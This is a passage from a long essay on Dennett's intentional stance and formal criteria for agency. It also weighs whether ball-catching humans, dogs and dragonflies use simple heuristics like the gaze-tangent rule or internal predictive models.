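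According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. In the noisiest frame, mentioning the bars did not make the description any shorter. Dennett concluded that the pattern was no longer there, even though the same program had produced the frame.

His next example was the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, turns on or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns off or stays off. Anyone can predict the grid perfectly from these rules. Yet some groups of cells glide across it, and such groups could in principle form a general-purpose computer of around ten trillion cells.

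Suppose this computer is playing chess. One could predict its next move by updating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or by asking which move is best for White. The second method is vastly quicker, and it gives the wrong answer only if the program plays badly or stray debris breaks the machine.

The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagined two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who both get rich betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to work harder.

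A heuristic can relate to the intentional stance as Brown's pattern relates to Jones's. If we assume that Elvis the corgi wants to reach his ball quickly, we can predict his route into Lake Michigan fairly well. That assumption doesn't explain why he tended to enter the water slightly early, but a rule of thumb might. A biologist who wants to know which rule Elvis uses should therefore pay most attention to his errors.

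### Between Searle and plain realism

Dennett called his position mild realism. Jerry Fodor, a stronger realist, held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them, like sentences in a language of thought. Richard Rorty held that the pattern we see in people's behaviour exists only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett disagreed with both. He thought the pattern was beyond serious doubt, but that it was a separate question whether something in the brain with roughly the same structure produces it.

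Dennett also disagreed with Searle, who thought that Ludwig's desire for the ball is a fact beyond how Ludwig behaves. Dennett thought there was no such further fact. In his view, if a person deceives herself or seems to hold contradictory beliefs, two interpretations may fit her equally well, and then nothing settles exactly what she believes.

On this view, an animal can behave in accordance with a wise rule without containing that rule. Dennett compared this with birds' wings, whose shape conforms to principles of aerodynamics that the bird does not represent. In Quine's terms, a real pattern shows only that a rule fits the animal's behavior. Natural selection may explain why it fits so well, but the rule might still play no part in guiding the animal.

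### Lookup tables and puppets

Many people object that something could show this pattern of behavior without having beliefs. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to anything anyone could say to it. A puppet might behave like a person because a person is pulling the strings. We could predict both well by taking the intentional stance, but few of us would say that either has beliefs.

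Dennett argues in *True Believers* that sufficiently varied behaviour severely limits what can be inside a system, which supplies a reply about the lookup table. When designers extend what a system can do by a tenth, its inner complexity tends to grow many times over. A lookup table grows especially fast, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different strings of 20 words. The brain is finite, compact and quick, so it must rely on general principles that it can apply to new cases.

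This is a good reason to think nobody will ever meet such a table, but it does not show that the table would lack beliefs if it existed. By Dennett's criterion, it apparently would have them. He could avoid that result by looking for patterns in inner processes as well as outward behaviour. People take longer over harder questions, for example, and the steps they go through have a structure. Describing a person as reasoning might therefore compress a record of her inner states, but it would not compress a record of the table's.

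The puppet is an easier case. Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system the beliefs that its own experience makes available. The puppet carries on as before if its eyes are covered, but starts bumping into things if the puppeteer is blindfolded. We have to consider what the puppeteer can see to predict the puppet, so the pattern belongs to the puppeteer, or to the two of them together.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem in a discussion of jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). If calling a system an agent means only that we can predict its behavior reliably by taking the intentional stance, we still need a reason to expect the stance to work in situations nobody has observed. jbkjr agreed that this expectation requires further assumptions about how the system works inside.

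### Calculating whether something is an agent

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate which stance to take towards a system. It defines a *device* as a system that follows a rule leading directly from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* as one that has a goal and mostly takes the best available action towards it. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over the possible devices, and let A be the same average for the possible agents. An observer who initially considers the two kinds of system equally likely should put the probability that the system is an agent at A/(A + D).

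Treating the stone as an agent isn't useful, because even if it "wants" to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which physics predicts directly. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "start heating if it is too cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature near the setting". A mechanical description of the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

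Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices determined each move from the previous move and whatever was in front of the triangle. The possible agents each had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score is better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

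| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 92.14 with a fixed goal, 30.30 if goals can change | Depends on the agents considered |
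| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

The odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1 when the triangle went straight to a balloon. They rose to nearly 100,000 to 1 when it took a clumsy route to a balloon that was hard to reach, because simple reactions would rarely have got it there.

The results depend heavily on which explanations the observer considers. The triangle that changed course looked like a device until the researchers considered agents whose goals could change. The triangle that turned at walls was unlikely to look like an agent, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the probability subjective.

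Their distinction also differs from the one between following a heuristic and merely seeming to. A system that follows the heuristic "turn right when there is a wall in front" counts as a device, and an ant that follows a rule of thumb might well count as a device too.

### A utility function for a rock

A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much an agent wants it, and a rational agent tries to make that number as high as it can. If we can choose any function, every behaviour maximises one. For a rock, let the utility be 1 if it lies still and 0 if it moves. A rock lying still then maximises its utility, as if it preferred to lie still. If someone kicks it and it rolls, we can revise the function so that rolling after a kick also scores 1.

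It is even easier to give every outcome a utility of 0, because all actions are then equally good and whatever the rock does is optimal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this problem has been familiar since around 2000 in research on inferring goals from behaviour. They add that one could also say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock.

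These functions don't help predict what the rock will do. The zero function fits anything the rock does, and the revised function gives the right answer only because someone has copied the rock's behaviour into it. Dennett's objection to treating a lectern as an agent applies to both.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study what it takes to treat a system as an agent ("as-if" agency) and leave open whether true agency requires more. They describe a system by how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. To interpret it, one imagines an environment and an event that counts as success. The interpretation fits if no other behaviour would have a better chance of succeeding at least once.

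Every system can be interpreted as an agent in a way that fits its behaviour. If the system never acts at random, at least one such interpretation fits only that behaviour, because we can imagine an environment in which any departure from what the system does makes success impossible. A system that acts at random cannot be uniquely best in this way, because it is equivalent to a mixture of non-random systems that would each do just as well.

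Even when a system's goal is clear, its behaviour may also fail to show what it believes. In one example, an agent either succeeds at its first step and enters place X, or fails and enters place Y, and it cannot tell where it is. Action A succeeds in X and action B succeeds in Y. Even if X is nine times as likely as Y, the agent should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded and has nothing more to gain. An observer could easily conclude that the agent was convinced it was in Y.

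McGregor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish believing that a jar holds seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits in it is 49. Searle made a similar point about "left" and "wheel nearest the centre".

The companion paper, McGregor, timorl and Virgo's *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether Orseau and colleagues' method could distinguish agents from non-agents. The theorem rules out tests that look for behaviour only an agent could show, since there is no such behaviour. But Orseau and colleagues ask which explanation is more economical, and an imaginary environment that lists everything the rock does is not economical. McGregor and colleagues admit they cannot yet say which interpretations are better than others.

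Abel and colleagues argue that every part of agency depends on a frame of reference. Someone has to decide where the agent ends and what counts as the source of an action, a meaningful goal or adapting to circumstances. A stick in a person's hand, for example, could be part of her or part of her surroundings. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples don't justify that, because there may be good reasons for choosing one frame over another. They mention predictive power as a possible reason, which would bring them close to Dennett.

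### Reading beliefs from inner states

Another way to limit the possible interpretations is to look inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, asked when we can read a machine's inner states as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must act without seeing everything that matters.

Their interpretation assigns to each of the machine's inner states a set of probabilities about something hidden. When an input moves the machine into a new state, the new probabilities must be those given by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. The machine's output must also be the best action given those probabilities and the goal the interpretation attributes to it.

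In their worked example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1. We can read it as the probability that a hidden switch is in position 1 rather than position 2. At 0.5, the machine gives output 2. On the model that the interpretation attributes to it, the switch then has a 0.45 chance of being in position 1. Input 1 arrives with probability 0.9 if the switch is in position 1, and 0.4 if it is in position 2. If input 1 does arrive, Bayes' rule gives:

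(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The machine's own equations, which do not include a switch, also take it from 0.5 to 0.648. If input 2 arrives instead, both calculations give 0.12. The two calculations agree for every other starting state too.

This is much harder than Putnam's labelling of a rock, because the same assignment of beliefs to states has to work for every input. But the hidden switch need not exist, because Biehl and Virgo require the machine's beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily true. The interpretation would still hold if the inputs were random.

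A rock still passes Biehl and Virgo's test trivially, because we can treat it as having one inner state and one output, and say that it is always certain of the same thing. But an animal that revised its estimates by a rough rule of thumb would fail under the interpretation that most interests a biologist, because the test requires it to follow Bayes' rule exactly.

### Classes of information processing

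Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject the idea that agency depends on a frame of reference. They also deny that behaviour alone can reveal it, since the best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and systems that behave alike can work quite differently inside. They divide systems into three classes:

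- **Class I** systems respond only to the present input.
- **Class II** systems also have a memory of past inputs, but respond by a fixed rule.
- **Class III** systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

On their account, every agent belongs to Class III, but not everything in Class III is an agent. They simulated one system of each class: a thermostatic switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past inputs) and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed each one a regularly oscillating signal and plotted its output against its input. The switch followed two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop every cycle, while the adaptive one's loop gradually shifted.

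The differences are measurable, but the classes still depend on how one describes the system. If we counted the adaptive memristor's sensitivity as part of its memory, it would follow a fixed rule with a larger memory and could belong to Class II. Kagan and colleagues reason this way about the ordinary memristor, whose resistance changes while its equations stay the same. Their graphs of output against input are also evidence from behaviour, although they collected it under controlled conditions.

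Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats under Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, under Class II. The thermostat in their simulation turns on and off on a fixed schedule regardless of its input, so it does not control temperature.

Even if the classes were clear, a system could use a heuristic without being in Class III. An ant that judged every crack by the same fixed rule would need a memory or a scent trail, but it would not need to revise the rule. It could follow a rule of thumb without meeting Kagan and colleagues' condition for agency.

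### Steering things at a distance

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth suggests a simpler way to deal with the rock. He thinks what matters is whether a thing steers something at a distance from itself. We can say a rock optimises its own position, but leaving it in a messy room doesn't make the room any tidier. A person left there may tidy the room, and a child left with a bowl of sweets will soon eat them all.

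This suggestion works well for the easy cases. The lectern affects only itself, whereas a thermostat keeps a room near a certain temperature. But a copepod swimming towards a lamp mainly changes its own position, so it would be grouped with the rock. The child is also a difficult case, because she wants to taste the sweets, and the empty bowl is a side effect.

The suggestion also covers too many cases. Wherever rain lands on the slopes around a hollow in a field, a puddle is likely to form in the same place. But if someone builds a low bank across one of the slopes, the water on that side collects behind it, whereas a dog would go round the bank to reach its ball.

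Mrs Gardner's caller would behave like the dog. If the nearest wine shop were closed, the caller would probably try another and still bring the bottle. The Earthling can count on this without knowing which shops are open. A thermostat is more like the hollow, because its only response to a cold room is to turn on the boiler. If the boiler is broken, the room stays cold.

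## Catching a ball: as-if models and process models

You can predict that a dog will go round a bank to reach its ball without saying how the dog finds the way. Similarly, many scientific models are *as-if models*, which are meant to predict behaviour but not to describe what produces it. A *process model* is meant to describe the steps that produce the behaviour. Psychologists debating which kind of model they need often use the example of catching a ball. It is a good example because an experimenter can change the ball's flight and see what the catcher does.

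### The billiard player and the outfielder

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for as-if models in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He described an expert billiard player who makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the balls' best paths, could judge every angle by eye and could do the sums in an instant. Friedman did not think billiard players do any of this, but he expected the formulas to predict an expert's shots, because a player whose shots regularly came out differently would not be an expert. He defended economic theory in the same way, arguing that if people choose as if they had calculated their best option, an economist can use that calculation to predict their choices without caring what goes on in their heads.

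The biologist Richard Dawkins similarly wrote that someone catching a ball behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations", in a passage quoted in Gigerenzer's *Embodied Heuristics* (2021). He added that something functionally equivalent to the mathematics goes on at a subconscious level. This goes further than Friedman, since it implies that something in the catcher corresponds to the calculation, but Dawkins did not say what. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes a more definite proposal, made by Saxberg in 1987. His is a process model, so it could be false even if fielders always caught the ball. He suggested that outfielders perceive the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, and use them in an inner simulation of its flight, which lets them run to the predicted landing point and wait.

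Gigerenzer (2020), in *How to Explain Behavior?*, argued that a heuristic is also a claim about the process. It specifies what information a person looks for, when the search stops and how the person then decides. One of his examples is the pricing of used BMWs. On the standard economic account, dealers behave as if they constantly adjusted the price to the latest market news. But when Gigerenzer and a colleague studied 628 dealers, they found that 97 per cent set a price, left it alone for about four weeks on average, and lowered it if the car had not sold.

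Gigerenzer gave two ways to recognise an as-if model. It may describe computations that would take impossibly long to carry out, or it may make no claim about the steps of a process, so that evidence about those steps cannot count against it. He used astronomy to illustrate how as-if models differ from process models. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted the planets' positions very well, though few people may have believed that planets move like that, while Kepler's ellipses describe how they really move.

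But a model can describe a real process without describing a heuristic. Ellipses describe how planets move and the law of falling bodies describes how stones fall, but planets and stones don't use them. For a rule to be a fielder's heuristic, it has to guide how the fielder runs as well as describe it.

### Keeping the ball rising steadily

The simplest form of the *gaze heuristic* applies when the ball is already high in the air. The player looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts speed to keep the angle between the line of sight and the ground constant. This works badly while the ball is still climbing, because a player trying to hold the angle constant would back away from a ball that was going to land in front. A related rule, from a 1968 analysis by the physicist Seville Chapman, avoids this problem. The player runs so that the tangent of the angle rises at a constant rate. The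 tangent is the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the player.

To see why the rule makes sense, suppose there is no air resistance and the ball starts and finishes at eye level. Let *v* be its horizontal speed, *u* its initial upward speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity.

1. After *t* seconds, the ball's height is *ut* − ½*gt*².
2. The ball returns to eye level at time *T* = 2*u*/*g*. So *u* = ½*gT*, and the height at time *t* is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*).
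3. A fielder standing at the landing point is *v*(*T* − *t*) away from the ball horizontally, because the ball will cover that distance in the time left.
4. Dividing the height by the distance cancels *T* − *t*. If α is the angle of gaze, tan α = *gt*/(2*v*).

With a horizontal speed of 20 metres per second, tan α is 0.245*t*. If the ball sets off at 45 degrees, it stays up for 4.1 seconds and lands 82 metres away. The table gives the tangent for three fielders who stand still.

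| Time since launch | Ball will land 10 m in front of the fielder | Ball will land on the fielder | Ball will land 10 m behind the fielder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.211 | 0.245 | 0.292 |
| 2 seconds | 0.395 | 0.490 | 0.645 |
| 3 seconds | 0.503 | 0.735 | 1.367 |

The tangent grows by the same amount each second only for a fielder in the right place to catch the ball. If its growth slows, the fielder should run forward, and if its growth speeds up, the fielder should run back. The fielder does not need to know the ball's speed, the strength of gravity or the figure of 0.245. The rule is a heuristic because it ignores nearly everything a physicist would want to measure.

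McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, explained why the rule works even though real balls do not fly in parabolas. The angle of gaze falls to 0 degrees if the ball lands in front of the fielder, and reaches 90 degrees, where the tangent becomes infinite, if the ball passes overhead. If the tangent rises steadily from a positive value, the angle stays between these limits. Any steady rate therefore brings the fielder and the ball together, provided the fielder can run fast enough to maintain it.

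### Fielders on film

McLeod and Dienes tested the rule on six skilled catchers, including a professional footballer. A bowling machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls towards each catcher, aimed to land up to about 10 metres in front of or behind him. For the first 840 milliseconds, a ball follows almost the same path whether it will land 5 metres in front of the catcher, on him or 5 metres behind him. Yet in 74 per cent of catches, the catcher had started running the right way by then.

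Unless they had only a metre or two to cover, the men were still moving when they made the catch. A fielder who knew where the ball would land could have run there and waited. McLeod and Dienes then raised the machine's angle from 45 to 64 degrees, which kept the ball in the air for about four seconds instead of three. In the runs they compared, the fielder ran more slowly when the flight was longer, and again arrived at the same time as the ball.

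The running speeds varied a great deal, but the tangent's acceleration stayed close to zero. In a random sample of 42 successful catches from the first experiment, it departed reliably from zero in only three. Failing to detect a departure is not very strong evidence by itself, but in the runs that McLeod and Dienes plotted, the departures were smaller than those the fielder would have seen if he had been about to miss by 2 metres.

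In one of the misses, a fielder was slow to start running back for a ball that was going over his head. The tangent grew at an increasing rate throughout the flight, and he kept accelerating until the ball passed just out of reach, as a fielder following the tangent rule would.

McLeod and Dienes did not claim to have shown that fielders cannot predict the landing point, since the men might have known it without using it. The films also could not show how the brain keeps the tangent's acceleration near zero. The brain need not calculate tangents, because a signal that roughly tracked the acceleration would be enough.

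In *Embodied Heuristics*, Gigerenzer used findings like these to argue that as-if models fail by Friedman's own standard of prediction. A player who calculated the landing point should run straight there and be able to say where it is. Real players often run in a slight arc, and even experienced ones are poor at judging where a ball will land. This is a good objection to Saxberg's model, but not to every as-if model. One that included the effort of running might also predict that a player with time to spare would slow down.

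### Balls that could not exist

The main theories of catching predict that fielders will run similar paths for ordinary balls. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, therefore changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. According to Brown University (2010), eight varsity baseball players and four softball players wore headsets and ran freely in a room about 12 metres square. Some of the virtual balls followed physically impossible paths. The players ran forward or backward to cancel the tangent's acceleration, as Chapman's rule predicts. The results went against trajectory prediction and a third theory, that fielders run to keep the ball's image moving in a straight line.

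Warren concluded that players do not need a model of physical laws in their heads. The experiment is strong evidence against the hypothesis that fielders make one prediction and then run to the spot, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis that they keep revising the prediction as the ball moves.

*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) models that second kind of fielder. The model combines what the fielder sees with two constants, the strength of gravity and the size of the ball. At launch, the flight time is 2*s*ω/(*g*θ), where *s* is the ball's diameter, *g* is the strength of gravity, θ is the angle the ball takes up in the field of view, and ω is the rate at which the angle of gaze rises. A football 0.22 metres wide, launched from 40 metres away, takes up 0.0055 radians. If the angle of gaze rises at 0.43 radians per second, the formula gives a flight time of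 3.5 seconds. If gravity were 10 per cent stronger, a ball with the same flight time would have to start upward faster, so the angle of gaze would rise at 0.47 radians per second. A catcher who assumed ordinary gravity would expect the ball to stay up for 3.85 seconds rather than 3.5.

Aguado and López-Moliner tested this in virtual reality with gravity at its normal strength, 10 per cent stronger or 10 per cent weaker. They analysed data from 11 people, who each completed 900 trials. The ball always landed 3 metres from the starting position and disappeared for the last tenth of its flight. Participants moved to where they thought it would land and pressed a button when they thought it had arrived.

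Under strong gravity, people overestimated the flight time and moved further away from the ball, as the predictive model implies. The tangent rule implied that they would move forward, and adding adjustable parameters to its model did not remove this mismatch. The paths fitted best on the assumption that people gave Earth's gravity a weight of about 19 per cent and the virtual gravity about 81 per cent.

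This is the best evidence so far that catchers use something more than the tangent rule, but the tangent rule still accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in average speed towards or away from the ball's starting point, compared with 98 per cent for the predictive model. Participants also had to take only a few steps, whereas an outfielder may have to run a long way. Aguado and López-Moliner say that the two models are almost indistinguishable under normal gravity, and that Fink and colleagues' results therefore do not contradict theirs. That claim is plausible for ordinary flights, but every ball in their experiment flew in a parabola, so they did not test it on balls that changed course.

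They also leave open whether people store a value for gravity. The moving image contains clues to the ball's acceleration, and a catcher might respond to those clues directly. If so, part of the predictive model is itself an as-if model.

### Two dogs and a Frisbee

For *How Dogs Navigate to Catch Frisbees* (2004), Shaffer, Krauchunas and colleagues looked for a catching rule in animals by fixing small cameras to the heads of two dogs. The dogs ran so that the Frisbee's image moved in a straight line at a constant speed. When the Frisbee swerved sharply, a dog kept the image on the old line until it apparently no longer could, then started a new one. A dog that steers like this does not need the formula Searle wrote out for Ludwig.

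It is less clear that the dogs were following a rule about straight lines. Suppose a dog controls the Frisbee's vertical and horizontal angles separately, and their tangents rise from zero at steady rates of 0.2 and 0.1 per second. The first tangent is then always twice the second, so the image moves in a straight line even though nothing in the dog is checking for one. Mindreadings' *The Frisbee Catching Simulation* demonstrates a similar difficulty, because a single control model that had already reproduced the optical paths of baseball fielders also reproduced paths like those of the dogs. The cameras provide good evidence of what the dogs saw, but straight paths from two dogs cannot show which rule produced them.

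### A planner that seems to follow rules

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, simulated a catcher that had none of these rules in its program. The catcher estimates the position and speed of both the ball and itself, and tracks how uncertain those estimates are. Using a model of the ball's flight, it searches for the sequence of movements that best balances ending up near the ball, reducing uncertainty about where the ball is, and saving effort. After making the first movement, it observes the ball again and makes a new plan. For realism, the researchers based the catcher's forward speed on Usain Bolt's sprints, made it slower when running backwards, and blurred its view of anything away from the centre of its gaze.

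The first simulation copied an experiment with a human catcher, in which the ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and landed about 6 metres from where the catcher started. The simulated catcher's path satisfied the four best-known catching rules about as closely as people's paths do. For example, the tangent of the angle of gaze rose steadily, and the compass direction from catcher to ball stayed constant to within 5 degrees.

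They then sent the ball to a point 14 metres away, too far for the catcher to reach in 3 seconds by running backwards. The catcher turned its back on the ball, sprinted, and turned round again near the end. None of the four rules fitted this run. The baseball player Willie Mays also turned his back on the ball before making a famous catch in the 1954 World Series. According to *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* (2014), Chodosh and colleagues thought that real fielders generally look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at top speed and wait. The men whom McLeod and Dienes filmed did not do that, but none of them had to run so far that he had to take his eyes off the ball.

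The simulation also suggests when each strategy is useful. An outfielder has about 3 seconds to make a catch and a reaction delay of about 0.2 seconds, so it makes sense to keep watching the ball and correcting. When the delay is long compared with the flight and predictions are reliable, the simulated catcher relies on prediction alone. When predictions are unreliable, it repeatedly looks back at the ball, and if the delay is also long, it misses.

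The tangent rule fits this catcher's behaviour in the first experiment, but the catcher follows a plan based on a model of the ball's flight. The heuristic is only an observer's summary of what the catcher does. So even a perfect match between a fielder's path and the tangent rule would not show that the fielder uses the rule.

The simulation also doesn't show that people plan like this. Belousov and colleagues offered it as an explanation at the computational level, Marr's top level, and they collected no new data from people. A human fielder might use a simple feedback loop tuned by practice, and the simulation would then explain why the loop works well without describing the loop itself. Applied to people, their planner is an as-if model, and a better one than Saxberg's because it predicts how fielders actually run.

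Gigerenzer would object to calling the rules optimal. In *How to Explain Behavior?*, he argued that an optimal solution exists only when one knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The simulated catcher has the right equation for the ball's flight and a known amount of random error, while an outfielder faces unmeasured wind and spin. The objection is fair, but it applies mainly to the word "optimal".

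Planning has the advantage, as an explanation, of not needing an extra rule for when to switch from one catching rule to another. *Computational elements of natural vision* (2025) raises the question of how people would decide when to switch, and presents Belousov and colleagues' work as an alternative to a collection of separate rules. Fielders also have to judge whether a ball is worth chasing. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that fielders do not base this judgement on cancelling the tangent's acceleration. The tangent rule may guide the run, but fielders must judge whether to chase the ball in some other way.

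### Dragonflies

Insects have much smaller brains than outfielders, so they seem more likely to catch things by simple rules. In *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*, Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the hunting flights of robber flies and killer flies in three dimensions. A predator using proportional navigation turns at a fixed multiple of the rate at which its line of sight to the prey turns. If the multiple is 3 and the line of sight turns at 10 degrees per second, the predator turns at 30 degrees per second. It does not need to know the prey's distance or speed. *Avoiding obstacles while intercepting a moving target* (2022) reports that a similar feedback rule can explain how robber flies steer round obstacles during the chase, though it draws on fairly few flights.

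Dragonflies catch between 83 and 97 per cent of the other insects they pursue in the air. Their flight paths also look like proportional navigation. But researchers who analysed hundreds of captures concluded that many other strategies would fit the paths just as well, according to the review *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*.

Mischiati and colleagues (2015), in *Internal models direct dragonfly interception steering*, therefore measured the movements of the dragonfly's head as well as its path. A dragonfly turns its head to keep the prey in the sharpest part of its vision. When its body turns, the prey's image shifts unless the head turns the other way. If the head only reacted to what the eye sees, it would lag behind, because vision takes time. Instead, the head moved in near-perfect synchrony with the motion it was correcting, according to the University of Maryland's *Alumnus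 Matteo Mischiati is lead author of sensorimotor control study in Nature*. An earlier conference abstract by Mischiati, Lin and colleagues, *Active head control and its role in steering during dragonfly interception flights*, reported that the image drifted by about 5 degrees.

Mischiati and colleagues concluded that the dragonfly has three kinds of internal model. One predicts how its own movements will shift the prey's image, another predicts the prey's movement, and the third works backwards from a desired movement to the command that would produce it. These models control most of the steering, and the dragonfly uses vision to react when the prey moves unexpectedly.

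Newspapers overstated these findings. Tropical Synapses' blog post *Doll's Eyes, Dragonflies, and the Media Gets It Wrong Again* (2014) objected to a headline saying that dragonflies can perfectly predict their prey's movements. It pointed out that the head mainly compensates for the dragonfly's own flight, and compared this with the eye-steadying reflex that Searle discussed. The comparison is reasonable, but such a reflex does not account for the dragonfly's predictions about its prey, and the early head movements still show that the dragonfly does more than react to what it sees.

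Lin and Leonardo (2017), in *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception*, found simpler rules at an earlier stage of the hunt, when a perched dragonfly decides whether to take off. They moved a 2-millimetre bead overhead as artificial prey, presenting it 250 times to 14 dragonflies. In 100 of 105 take-offs, the dragonfly first flicked its head towards the bead. The flick lasted about 54 milliseconds and turned the head by 27 degrees on average. The dragonfly then followed the bead smoothly for about 0.3 seconds before taking off. At take-off, its gaze was off target by 3.8 degrees on average before successful flights and by 8.8 degrees before abandoned flights.

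Some researchers had thought that the dragonfly measures distance by flicking its head and detecting how much the prey's image shifts. Lin and Leonardo calculated that this would be very difficult. To tell prey 35 centimetres away from prey 60 centimetres away, the dragonfly would have to detect a difference of about 10 degrees per second while its head was turning at about 1,000 degrees per second.

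It relies instead on whether an object's apparent size and speed together fit those of suitable prey. A 2-millimetre fly passing 40 centimetres away at 1 metre per second spans about 0.28 degrees of the dragonfly's view and moves at about 140 degrees per second. A 10-centimetre bird 20 metres away would look the same size, but if it flew at 10 metres per second it would seem to move a fifth as fast. A dragonfly that checked this relationship could ignore the bird without knowing how far away it was.

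Unlike the other take-off rules, the last heuristic requires the dragonfly to predict when the prey will pass directly overhead and time its departure accordingly. A dragonfly seems to use simple rules to choose its prey and internal models to chase it, although Gigerenzer's contrast between simple rules and calculated trajectories suggests that an animal must use one or the other. Some fish may combine rules and models during the chase itself. *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* (2024) reports that their pursuits best fit a mixture of forecasting and feedback.

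### Finding the rule inside

In a few cases, we know the rule without having to infer it from behaviour. *A Simple Heuristic Successfully Used by Humans, Animals, and Machines* (Gigerenzer and Gray, 2017) includes the Sidewinder missile among the users of the gaze heuristic. We know that the missile steers to keep a heat source at a constant angle because engineers built it to do so. Pilots can also use a version of the rule consciously. When US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines in 2009, its pilots had to decide whether they could glide to an airport. The co-pilot, Jeffrey Skiles, later explained that a point the plane cannot reach rises in the windscreen. The airport was rising in the windscreen, and they landed on the Hudson River instead.

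A dog has no blueprint and cannot report its reasons, so researchers have to separate the cue from what it normally indicates. A steadily rising tangent usually means that the fielder is on course, but for some balls it does not. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (McBeath, Nathan and colleagues, 2008) describes balls hit so steeply, and with so much spin, that their paths have loops or sharp points near the top. Even professionals sometimes approach these balls awkwardly. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite this work as evidence that fielders keep cancelling the tangent's acceleration even on these flights. If so, the awkward approaches may result from following the rule, which would make them much better evidence for it than another successful catch.

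Prediction causes its own kinds of mistakes. *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* (2021) describes a chasing experiment in which people sometimes turned before they could have seen their target turn, and sometimes when it did not turn at all. Someone who only reacted to the target's turns would have no reason to turn at those times.

Experimenters could use virtual reality to induce both kinds of mistake. If they added a false acceleration to the ball's image but left other clues to its landing place intact, a fielder who relies on the tangent should run to the wrong place. They could also hide the ball for half a second and change its course while it was hidden. A fielder with a model of its flight could keep running towards the old landing point, while one who relied only on the tangent would have no guidance until the ball reappeared.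 These tests would not rule out every rival rule, but they would show which information controls the running.

Recordings from inside an animal can narrow the possibilities further. *A predictive focus of gain modulation encodes target trajectories in insect vision* (Wiederman, Fabian and colleagues, 2017) reports that some nerve cells in dragonflies respond more strongly to a small target just ahead of its previous path, and less strongly to one elsewhere. If the target disappears for a moment, the sensitive region spreads forward along the path. These cells plausibly help a dragonfly anticipate its prey. To test whether they guide the chase, researchers would need to shift the sensitive region artificially and see whether the dragonfly aimed at the wrong place.

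## What makes an inner state a model of the environment

A dragonfly seems to chase its prey using internal models, while a fielder may need only a rule about the angle of his gaze to catch a ball. This contrast requires a standard for what counts as a model. Otherwise the fielder's sense of the angle might count as a model of the ball.

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, started from the fact that thinking lets people predict events. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will bear a train before anyone builds it. Craik divided this process into three steps. The engineer translates the bridge into symbols, such as numbers, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a fact about the bridge.

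Some machines already did much the same. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys on levers to add several oscillations, because the tide is a sum of oscillations. The moon raises a tide about every 12.42 hours and the sun every 12. Suppose that in a harbour the moon's tide rises 2 metres above the average sea level and the sun's 0.7 metres. High water is 2.7 metres above average when the two tides are in step, and 1.3 metres about a week later, when they are out of step. A machine with a pulley for each oscillation goes through the same pattern much faster than the sea does.

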